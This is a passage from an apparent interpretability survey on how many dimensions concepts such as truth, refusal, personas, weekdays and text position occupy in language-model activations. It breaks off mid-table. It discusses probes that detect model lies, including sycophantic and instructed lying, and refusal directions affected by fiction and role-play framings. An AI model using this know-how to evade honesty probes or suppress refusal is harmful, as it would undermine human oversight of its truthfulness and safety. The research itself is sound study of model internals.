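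A probe that uses $t_G$ avoids the problem. Bürger and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.98 along $t_G$ in LLaMA3-8B for affirmative and negated statements together. Their classifier, which combines $t_G$ with a direction for polarity, was 93.9% accurate on topics absent from its training data and 93.8% accurate on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-playing scenarios. They found a similar plane in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B.

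Bürger and colleagues tested whether two directions are enough by averaging the centred activations of the true and of the false statements in each dataset and applying PCA to the averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained just over 60% and had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with $t_G$ and $t_P$, respectively. Statements joined by "and" or "or" and translations into German didn't produce a third prominent component.

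Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional, and their data suggest it may have more dimensions. For affirmative statements, about 40% of the variance lies outside the first component, so explaining 80% of it would take more than one dimension. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but did not transfer to other topics, so each topic seems to have its own directions that correlate with truth. Subtracting $\mu_i$ also removes the direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements in general. Counting that direction as part of truth would bring the total to three.

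It is also unclear whether $t_P$ represents truth at all. The product $\tau p$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and both sentences link a city with its own country. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature such as "close association" could correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in its negated version, and $t_P$ follows this pattern.

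This reading affects the dimension count under the stricter definition of Engels and colleagues, who call a concept reducible if it splits into statistically independent parts. In a dataset where the four combinations of true or false with affirmative or negated are equally common, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are independent, so the plane reduces to two one-dimensional concepts. Ordinary text contains fewer negations, which makes the two coordinates strongly correlated, but this correlation comes from the text rather than from how the model stores them.

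### Other topics, tasks and kinds of lying

Later studies varied more than negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge correctness was alone enough to change the directions and how well the probes transferred. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes with more than two classes to compare the directions for "is true" and "is false", and reports that across 16 models they are not opposites. A linear probe with only two classes makes these directions opposites automatically, so it can hide a dimension that a third class would reveal.

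The widest test of transfer comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they used five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as valid and invalid inferences
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, based on whether people generally accept a behaviour

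They added two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic dataset, the model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims to be an expert gives a different one. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie. Three existing honesty benchmarks brought the total to ten datasets.

Within each dataset, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes for any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC on the two kinds of lying was only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of 0.28, below chance, on the five truth types. This makes sense because the label in that dataset is the opposite of factual truth. It suggests that the probe still detects factual truth, and that "this statement is true" and "this answer is honest" are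 different concepts that coincide only when the model is not asked to lie.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make a model represent sycophantic lying less like the factual, logical and fictional types. Probes trained on those three types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The base and chat versions of a model may therefore have different numbers of truth directions.

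### Does one direction work everywhere?

A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all ten datasets together performed well on each of them, which they take as evidence for a domain-general truth direction. The inference is weaker than it looks. For each kind of statement $k$, let $\delta_k$ be the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. If truth had a single direction, all the $\delta_k$ would be parallel. But a probe direction $w$ can succeed on every kind as long as

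$$w\cdot\delta_k > 0 \quad \text{for all } k$$

and the gaps are large compared with the noise. Suppose the ten differences are equally long and perpendicular to one another, so that the ten kinds have nothing in common. The sum of the differences then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with each of them, and with little noise it would classify all ten. Joint training can therefore produce a general direction by adding up specific ones.

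Transfer to a kind of statement the probe wasn't trained on is better evidence of a shared direction, because a probe would not transfer if the differences between true and false statements were perpendicular across kinds. By this standard, the five truth types share a direction, as do the topics studied by Bürger and colleagues, but sycophantic lying hardly shares it.

Ying and colleagues separated general from domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to obtain five perpendicular general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading benchmark. They then removed these five directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and extracted four more for each domain. Each set was accurate in its own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

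These numbers do not measure the dimension of truth, because the researchers chose how many directions to extract at each stage and, as discussed above, repeated probing can find many directions for a single difference. How probes transfer between domains is more informative. When the researchers erased the linear information about one truth type and trained new probes on the others, some of the new probes still worked in a few domains and failed completely in others. An optimisation over the results assigned the most capacity to subspaces that three to six domains share.

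Comparing directions is difficult for another reason. According to Ying and colleagues, Azizian and colleagues found in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. But an ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 dimensions equally, while fewer than 100 carry most of the variance in the activations of the 70B model. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

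$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This similarity predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Part of the agreement probably follows from the formula. A standard linear discriminant for dataset B has the direction $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\delta_B$. The numerator is then $w_A\cdot\delta_B$, the gap between true and false statements in B along A's probe, and the first square root is the spread along that probe. So the similarity measures how well probe A separates dataset B, relative to the best linear probe. The paper's probes come from logistic regression, so this holds only approximately. The result is a good reason to distrust near-zero ordinary cosines, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a direction.

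Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They added directions to Llama-8B's activations and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer to a factual question and a wrong answer of the same type. Adding specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions test only factual knowledge, so the test favours directions learned from facts. Still, they think it possible that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output.

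*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes a reason why a shared truth direction might exist. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model predicts text better if it tracks whether the text is reliable. A transformer with one attention layer developed a linear truth encoding from data in which the "true" attribute was just the one that appeared most often with a subject. Such an encoding would be shared across topics as long as the same kind of reliability matters for all of them.

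Vicidomini argues that the dimension of truth also depends on what the model knows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, he compared the first singular vector of the true-false differences with a logistic probe on the full activation. The singular vector's AUROC was 0.938 against the probe's 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, 0.792 against 0.854 on a dataset where the model completed only 32% of the facts correctly, and 0.638 against 0.841 on a mixture of two datasets. But a logistic probe also scores every statement along one direction, so the gap on the mixture shows that there is a better single direction than the first singular vector, not that truth needs more than one.

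### Refusal

Refusal also seems to have a yes-or-no label, since a model either declines a request or answers it. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) summarises Arditi and colleagues' influential finding that a single direction mediates refusal in many chat models. It also describes Zheng and colleagues' finding that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether they refuse it. Because models mostly refuse harmful requests, a comparison of refused and answered requests easily mixes harmfulness with refusal.

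Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for several directions by studying what training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless requests, and the harmful ones included requests disguised as fiction or role-play. In each layer, they recorded the activation $x$ at the first generated token before training and the corresponding activation $\mathcal{T}(x)$ afterwards, and fitted a linear map between them:

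$$\mathcal{T}(x) \approx Wx + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. A singular value decomposition of $W - I$ therefore gives perpendicular directions in the original activations, ordered by how strongly training changed the model's response to them.

The number of directions depends on the layer and on the training method. Pan and colleagues counted how many components explain a chosen share of the change. When they trained the model to label requests as safe or unsafe, the count was one throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one in the last layer. When they trained it to prefer some responses to others, the count kept rising to the end. They give no single total for refusal. Instead they describe four directions in layer 14, using a method that traces each direction back to the words that contribute to it:

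- Component 1 responds to harmful subject matter, such as "divisive ideologies".
- Component 2 responds to hypothetical narrative, with words such as "imagine" and "fictional".
- Component 5 responds to the name "ChatGPT", which Pan and colleagues connect with role-play because many role-playing prompts of this kind mention it.
- Component 6 responds to the combination of "imagine" with a stock phrase offering help.

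The first component contributes most to the dominant direction in layer 25, which governs refusal. Its relevance score is 0.52, and the other three score between 0.09 and 0.11 in absolute value.

These directions describe only what training changed. As Pan and colleagues point out, they may leave out concepts the model already represented before training. A singular value decomposition also returns perpendicular directions even if the underlying concepts overlap. The label "role-play" is based on one system's name in prompts of a particular style, so component 5 is weak evidence about role-play in general. The experiment does show that training a model on a two-way decision can change how it responds to several properties of the input, most of which are not refusal itself.

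Pan and colleagues also suggest that refusal occupies a subspace. In early layers, the best of the first 100 components predicted refusal nearly as well as a probe, although none of the components were similar to the probe's direction. They conclude that the probe combines several safety-related directions. But picking the best of 100 components inflates the apparent accuracy. The comparison with the probe also again uses ordinary cosine similarity, which can miss a shared direction when a few dimensions hold most of the variance.

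*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it covers. A cone consists of all combinations of a few basis vectors with nonnegative weights. The researchers trained cones of increasing dimension and sampled 256 directions from each to check that they all influence refusal.

Refusal could be one-dimensional even if a five-dimensional cone of directions influences it. Suppose the later layers respond only to one direction $r$. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $r$, so adding any of them, or any nonnegative combination of them, would move the activation along $r$. The cone shows that many directions can influence refusal, but to determine how many dimensions refusal has, we would also need to know whether later layers respond to those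 directions separately.

### Roles and personas

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares 275 personas, or roles, with one another in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The roles include editor, jester and oracle. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions to play a role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of the fully role-played responses, and did the same separately for the partly role-played ones. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

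After centring, explaining 70% of the variance required 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was almost the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, close to the model's default assistant persona, and bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at the other. Later components were less similar across models. The second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. Gemma's third component was nearly orthogonal to the third components of the other two models.

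The counts depend on the method. Lu and colleagues also replaced the roles with 240 character traits, and represented each trait by the difference between responses that show it and responses that avoid it. They then needed 4, 4 and 7 components, so the figure for Llama fell from 19 to 7 for the same model. Averaging over 1,200 responses also removes the variation within a role. On ordinary chat data, the components of the role space explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses.

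Other studies report both lower and higher numbers. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74 for sets of eight persona vectors, where the maximum possible rank is eight. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates 15 to 23 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, after reducing the activations to about 300 dimensions. It describes a curved manifold with professional roles in dense clusters and fictional characters in regions of negative curvature.

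This description is harder to interpret because the range comes from two estimators that measure different things. The Marchenko–Pastur method counts the directions whose variance exceeds what random noise would produce, so it approximates the subspace dimension, whereas the Levina–Bickel estimator approximates the manifold dimension. A strongly curved shape should have a larger subspace dimension than manifold dimension, so estimates in the same range would fit a fairly flat cloud. But neighbour-based estimates like Levina–Bickel tend to be too low in high dimensions, so the two numbers could also match by accident.

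The choice of personas also affects which directions come first. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses personas that include refusal, frustration, Chinese and Indian culture, and writing with emoji or in capital letters. Few people would call national culture and capital letters aspects of the same concept. The first three components in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B seem to describe behavioural constraints, adherence to an identity, and style. None is labelled as assistant-likeness, the first component in the study by Lu and colleagues.

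### One concept or a family of concepts?

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks whether separately discovered persona vectors form one structured space, and treats the small number of principal components as a good indicator that they do. A small number of components doesn't show whether the space represents one concept or several. If formality, warmth and expertise each had one direction and varied independently, their combinations would also fill a low-dimensional space. PCA would find that space, but the axes it found might not match the three traits.

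Role-play could involve a one-dimensional concept, distance from the default assistant, along with many concepts that describe the character. Results from Lu and colleagues partly support this. Moving activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to adopt a role completely, but large shifts often produced a mystical or theatrical style, so the direction also affects what kind of character the model plays. Lu and colleagues interpreted the other components mainly by inspecting which roles lay at each end, and they acknowledge that a rigorous interpretation would require steering experiments.

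The most direct test for distinguishing one multi-dimensional concept from a family of concepts is to vary properties in all combinations. Researchers could ask a model for formal and informal versions of both solitary and sociable characters, in equal numbers, and check whether the coordinates vary independently. The existing list of 275 roles is unsuitable for this test because its characters combine traits in stereotyped ways. For example, a model may place bards in an informal and theatrical region because the list contains no dull, systematic bards. If the coordinates stayed dependent with balanced prompts, and no rotation separated them, that would be evidence for a single concept.

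Blended characters would provide a second kind of evidence. As a character changes gradually from teacher to pirate, the activation could move smoothly through intermediate positions or jump between two clusters. Smooth movement would suggest that the model places roles in a continuous space, although a family of continuous traits would also produce it. A jump would suggest that the roles are a set of separate alternatives. The activations should come from single responses, because averaging over responses from both clusters would also give intermediate positions.

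In the third test, which is causal, researchers would swap one coordinate between two runs of a model and observe which behaviours change. If swapping a "warmth" coordinate changes warmth by the same amount for doctors, pirates and ghosts, the model represents warmth as a separate concept. If the effect depends on the other coordinates, the later layers use the position as a whole. The same test would apply to $t_G$ and $t_P$, but Bürger and colleagues leave to future work how interventions on their plane affect a model's output.

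The available evidence leans towards truth having several directions. Simple factual statements share a truth direction across topics. A second direction probably tracks whether a statement is true before any negation is applied, and honesty under pressure from a user seems to be largely separate. Whether role-play is a single direction is less certain, because no study has used balanced combinations of traits.

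How we judge a sparse autoencoder depends on whether role-play is a family of separate concepts or one multi-dimensional concept. Suppose the autoencoder's dictionary has one latent for formality and another for warmth. These are the right units if role-play is a family, and grouping them would combine separate concepts, but they are arbitrary pieces of role-play if it is one multi-dimensional concept.

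## How many dimensions do dates and running text take up?

Dates are easier to assess than role-play because their values are known in advance and come in a fixed order. In some language models, weekdays and months lie around a circle, which takes up two dimensions, with a third for how strongly the concept is present. Running text is harder to assess. Activations at later positions in a text spread over more directions than those at earlier positions, but because this is measured on whole activations, it doesn't show whether there are more concepts or whether the concepts have more dimensions.

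### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching SAE dictionaries, without choosing the concepts beforehand. They expected a large SAE to spread many atoms around a circle, as their ten-latent SAE did. Neighbouring atoms would then point in similar directions, so grouping atoms by similarity should gather all the atoms on the circle.

The search has three steps:

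1. Group the atoms by cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only the latents in that group, and skip inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. They found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they formed about 2,700 groups from 65,536 latents, inspected some 2,000 of the groups, and again found weekdays and months, but not years. The Mistral circles also contained related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

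The weekday group in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits, so its two coordinates clearly depend on each other. Its mixture index was 0.475, meaning a thin band contains almost half the points. The index would be about 0.29 for a perfect heptagon with equally common days, and part of the difference may be because some days are more common.

Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 groups by combining the two indices. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, but a different way of combining the indices moved months to 105th. The indices help narrow the search, but a high score does not show that a group represents an interpretable concept. Several groups that nobody has explained scored higher than the circles.

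It is unclear why the search found so few interpretable shapes. Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to recognise some, that most multi-dimensional concepts may have more than two dimensions, that their clustering method may be too weak, or that few multi-dimensional concepts exist. The method would also miss concepts whose atoms are almost perpendicular to one another.

### Calendar arithmetic

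A circle is useful for calculations that wrap around. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $a$ at the angle $\theta = 2\pi a/7$. Moving forward by $b$ days is then a rotation by $\varphi = 2\pi b/7$:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

The same rotation takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. If the days lay on a line, adding two days would work for Monday through Friday, but Saturday and Sunday would need a separate rule to wrap around to the start of the week.

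Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles in this way by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. The prompts paired every starting day or month with every duration up to one full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

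Random guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has circles for both concepts but does no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it. Llama and Mistral could not solve the same problems when they were written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The researchers therefore intervened on the circles in these two models. They took the activation at the token for the starting day, kept its first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a point on the unit circle. They then moved the point to the angle of another day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts, which removed other information about the original day. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that fits the new day.

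In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The circle is therefore enough to control the answer in these layers. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

The circular intervention also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but this comparison is less informative because the two interventions differ both in the subspace they use and in how they treat the rest of the activation. Replacing the five components left the rest unchanged, so it could still carry information about the original day.

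A further experiment in layer 5 of Mistral moved the point to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This supports treating the plane as one two-dimensional concept, because neither coordinate alone determines the angle.

Intervening on the circle from the SAE search also had an effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average score difference after the intervention was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to the prompts, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. Intervening in layer 6 with the same two planes still gave −2.32 for the SAE's plane, but 0.03 for the fitted plane. The SAE's training data included weekdays in ordinary text, which may have made its plane less specific to one layer and one set of prompts.

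The answer also seems to lie on a circle. In a regression at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral, the identities of the starting day and the duration explained 81.9% of the variance. Adding the cosine and sine of the answer's angle raised this to 91.2%.

In layer 30 of Mistral, the activations for "very early" and "very late" on a given day moved towards the previous and next day on the circle. The model can therefore use positions between the seven days, which favours treating the days as one continuous concept under Olah's continuity criterion. However, the prompts all concern days, so the result does not show how often the model uses these intermediate positions in ordinary text.

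### A count on a curve

Two dimensions are enough for the seven days of the week, but they become crowded when a concept has many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a task that depends on counting the length of a line of text. The count is a single number, so its manifold dimension is one, but the model represents it along a curve that spans several dimensions.

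A simplified example shows the benefit of the additional dimensions. Suppose a network places 100 counts evenly around a circle with radius 1. Neighbouring counts are only 0.063 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, so a little interference from other concepts could make 70 look like 71.

Now keep the length of the vectors the same, but divide their squared length equally between this circle and a second one in a perpendicular plane. The point goes round the second circle five times while it goes round the first once. Neighbouring counts are now about 0.23 apart, 3.6 times as far as before. In general, if mode $k$ carries a share $p_k$ of the squared length, two values separated by a small angle $\delta$ have the squared distance

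$$\lVert m(\theta+\delta)-m(\theta)\rVert^2 \approx \delta^2\sum_k k^2 p_k$$

Faster modes contribute more because of the factor $k^2$, but they can't replace the slow one. The second circle returns to the same point every 20 counts, so it can't distinguish 10 from 30. The slow circle gives the rough position and the fast one makes it precise, like the hour and minute hands of a clock.

Faster modes also allow a later layer to pick out a narrow range of counts with a linear readout. On a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily, so it cannot be highest at 40 and lower on both sides. On a single circle it can, but the peak is broad. The readout

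$$1 + 2\cos\theta$$

reaches zero only 33 counts away from its peak. With three modes, the readout $1 + 2(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta)$ reaches zero after 14 counts. It then has smaller ripples further away, which are the cost of using a limited number of modes.

A network could avoid these problems by giving each count its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 100 dimensions and lose the information that 70 is closer to 71 than to 20. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the order of the values and separates neighbours well enough for the task.

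### Why values might end up on curves

Arithmetic isn't the only possible reason for a circle. Text may produce one simply because neighbouring values occur in similar contexts. Suppose that training makes the similarity between the vectors for two weekdays depend only on how far apart the days are:

$$x_i\cdot x_j = g(i-j)$$

where the difference wraps around at the end of the week. Every row of the resulting table of similarities is then a shifted copy of the row above. The principal components of such a table are always sines and cosines, whatever the function $g$ is. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, the slowest sine and cosine have the largest variance, so the first two components after centring show a circle. The faster modes have less variance, but they are still present unless $g$ has no variation at their frequencies.

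This would explain why GPT-2 has circles that it cannot use for arithmetic, and why the twentieth century can look circular even though 1999 is not followed by 1900. When similarity falls with distance along an ordinary line, the leading principal components are also wave-like, and plotting two of them against each other gives a bent curve. A round PCA plot is therefore weak evidence for a cyclic concept. Interventions are needed to show that later layers use the angle.

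By the same argument, the number of dimensions probably depends on how much the values differ in the contexts where they occur. If Monday and Tuesday occur in very different contexts, $g$ falls quickly and the faster modes become stronger. If all weekdays occur in similar contexts, two dimensions contain nearly all the variance. Lubana and colleagues cite the counting study and Modell and colleagues' *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) to support treating concepts as low-dimensional manifolds instead of isolated directions.

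### Dimensions along a text

In running text, a token's position matters as well as its meaning. Lubana and colleagues measured how the dimension of activations changes with position in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using texts from the Pile, a large public collection. Their measure compares activations at the same position in many texts and is higher when the activations are less alike.

The measured dimension rose steadily with position, but it stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They plot the growth without giving figures. In the conference version of the paper, the dimension axes are marked from 90 to 120 for one model and from 300 to 500 for the other, with positions from 20 to 500. This suggests that the dimension grew by some tens of per cent in each model, well short of doubling.

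Part of the growth could come from a shrinking shared offset, because the measure does not centre the activations. If 10% of an activation's squared length lies along one shared direction and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 others, the measured dimension is about 93. If the shared part falls to 9%, the dimension rises to 112, although the activations still use the same directions. Subtracting the average at each position before measuring would rule this out.

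Lubana and colleagues also tested how much of an activation lies in the subspace spanned by the activations before it in the same text. With 500 preceding tokens, this subspace contained up to 80% of the variance, whereas 500 random directions would contain about 22% of evenly spread variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Later activations mostly reuse directions that appeared earlier in the text, even while different texts become less alike.

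### What an SAE assumes about successive tokens

The loss of a standard SAE treats every token separately and adds up the results over the $T$ tokens of a text. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latent values, given the activations and a prior belief about which values are likely. The reconstruction error measures the fit to the activations, and the penalty corresponds to the prior:

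$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The prior is a product of separate terms, so it treats the latents at different tokens as independent. In a text about football, a football latent that was active on the last ten tokens is likely to be active on the next one, but the penalty for using it is the same as in a text about cooking. The prior also gives the number of active latents the same distribution at every position, so it doesn't account for activations that become more complex along a text.

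Despite this assumption, the latents of a trained SAE need not be independent. The encoder reads the activation, which already contains information about earlier tokens, so a football latent can stay active throughout the text. The prior has the most influence when the SAE can't represent everything.

Lubana and colleagues prove that, for activations on a smooth manifold, an SAE with low error must use different sets of latents for some points that lie close together if it has no more active latents than the manifold has dimensions at a point. This result concerns the dimension near a single activation, which can be far lower than the dimension across texts. The measured growth alone therefore does not show that an SAE with, say, 64 active latents has too few.

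### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues propose a method with a different prior, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. (The conference version of the paper calls it a Temporal SAE.) It divides each activation into a predictable part, which comes from the preceding text, and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The method computes the two parts in order:

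1. A linear map followed by ReLU turns the current and earlier activations into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier codes. This gives the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, which can have any number of nonzero entries.
3. The method subtracts $Dz_{p,t}$ from the current activation.
4. A standard SAE encoder represents the remainder with a few active latents, which form the novel code $z_{n,t}$.

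Training minimises the error of the combined reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code. The prior therefore still assumes independence between tokens, but only for what the earlier text doesn't explain. The word "predictable" is slightly misleading, since the current activation determines the weights in the second step and so affects what the method selects from earlier text.

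The researchers trained this method and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On stories, the new method's normalised reconstruction error was 0.139, compared with 0.152 for the best standard SAE. On web text, both had an error of 0.139. On computer code, the new method was slightly worse, at 0.152 compared with 0.149. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the comparison does not hold sparsity fixed, because the new method uses a dense code as well as a sparse one.

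The two codes do different work. The predictable code accounts for 74 to 81% of the length of the reconstruction, but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance by itself. The novel code explains about 65%. To see which changes in a text each code follows, the researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared how similarly the parts and the codes arrange the same tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

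| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In stories, the predictable code grouped tokens by event, whereas standard SAEs tended to group identical words, such as every occurrence of "and". The predictable code also did better on garden-path sentences, which are easy to misread at first. For example, it connected the words in "The old man the boat" in a way that fits the correct reading, in which "man" is a verb.

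Some of this smoothness comes from the design, because an average over earlier tokens usually changes slowly even if the activations do not. In one story, the path of the predictable code had a tortuosity of 2.8 in a UMAP projection, compared with 76.9 for the original activations. Higher numbers mean a more winding path. The code is much smoother than the activations it describes, so its smooth path alone is not evidence that the model represents stories in this way.

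A causal test provides stronger evidence. The researchers arranged nine words in a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma 500 words from a random walk between neighbouring cells. The model began to predict neighbours correctly, and a plot of the predictable code showed the grid. When the researchers changed the code to that of another cell, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine cells. The same intervention essentially never worked with standard SAEs. The success rate is modest, but the model must have built its representation of the grid from the context, because the grid exists only in that text.

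The method's success seems to depend on the layer. It worked in layers about halfway through the models, but in layer 26 of Llama the novel code accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers may discard context that the model no longer needs to predict the next token, in which case a standard SAE's prior could suit them better.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate method with almost the same name that uses context differently. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information and trains them to have similar values on adjacent tokens of a text and different values across texts. The remaining latents can change freely. In Pythia-160m, the reserved latents organised exam questions by subject, and the others organised them mostly by grammar. The method is based on the assumption that meaning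 changes slowly, but it does not measure a concept's dimension or adapt to it.

### More concepts or larger ones?

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rising dimension as a growing number of concepts. This interpretation follows from the model behind their measure, in which every activation is a combination of single directions. If concepts can have several dimensions, the rise has more than one possible explanation.

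The measure shows how much activations from different texts differ, not how many concepts each activation contains. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 one-dimensional concepts, the measured dimension is about 925 if each text has ten of them at a given position. If each has twenty, it falls to about 735, because two texts are more likely to share concepts. The measure can therefore rise even if the number of concepts in each activation stays the same.

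This could happen because texts become more specific. After 20 tokens, many texts may still share a few general concepts, such as being a news report. After 500, one may be about a court case and another about a football match, and each may use directions that the other does not. The large overlap between an activation and its own context fits this explanation, but also the possibility that concepts gain dimensions as a text adds detail. A character in a story might at first differ from others only in age, and later also in mood, location and loyalty. As with role-play, it is unclear whether these are new dimensions of one concept or several new concepts.

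The grid of words is a clear case of context adding dimensions. A position in the grid needs two coordinates, and neither has any meaning before the walk begins. But this position is a new two-dimensional concept, so the number of concepts increases along with the number of dimensions.

Weekdays would allow a more direct test. Researchers could place the same sentences about the seven days after 20, 100 and 500 tokens of unrelated text, using the same unrelated texts for every day. At each length, they could average the activations for each day and count the directions in which the averages differ. If the averages stayed in the same two dimensions while the dimension across all texts rose, the growth would have to come from other concepts. If they spread into more directions, the weekday concept itself would have gained dimensions.

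## Can the number of active latents follow a concept's dimension?

The number of active latents can follow a concept's dimension in simple artificial data. When every input belongs to exactly one cluster of points and the clusters lie in subspaces of different dimensions, some SAEs use more active latents for the clusters with more dimensions. One design uses almost exactly as many latents as a cluster has dimensions, but only at a particular setting. It is unclear whether this holds in language models, where one activation usually contains several concepts.

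The main evidence comes from work by Hindupur and colleagues. Their summary of it, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), gives truth as an example of a concept that fits in one latent and role-play as one that may need many. Weekdays and line lengths, discussed above, are better examples of this contrast.

### Activation rules as projections

An SAE's encoder first computes a score for each latent, $v = W^{\top}x + b_e$, and then applies its activation rule $g$. Hindupur and colleagues show that common rules replace $v$ with the closest vector in some set $S$, which they call the constraint set:

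$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v\rVert^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector with no negative entries. If the scores are (0.9, −0.4, 0.6, 0.1), the closest such vector is (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0.1). For TopK, the vectors in $S$ also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. Setting a score to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the closest vector keeps the largest scores. With $k = 2$, it is (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). JumpReLU combines two projections, a shifted ReLU and a switch that turns each latent on or off.

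The constraint set determines how many latents can be active on one input. Together with the scores, it determines the region of activation space where each latent is active.

| Rule | Where a latent is active | Active count on one input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Any number |
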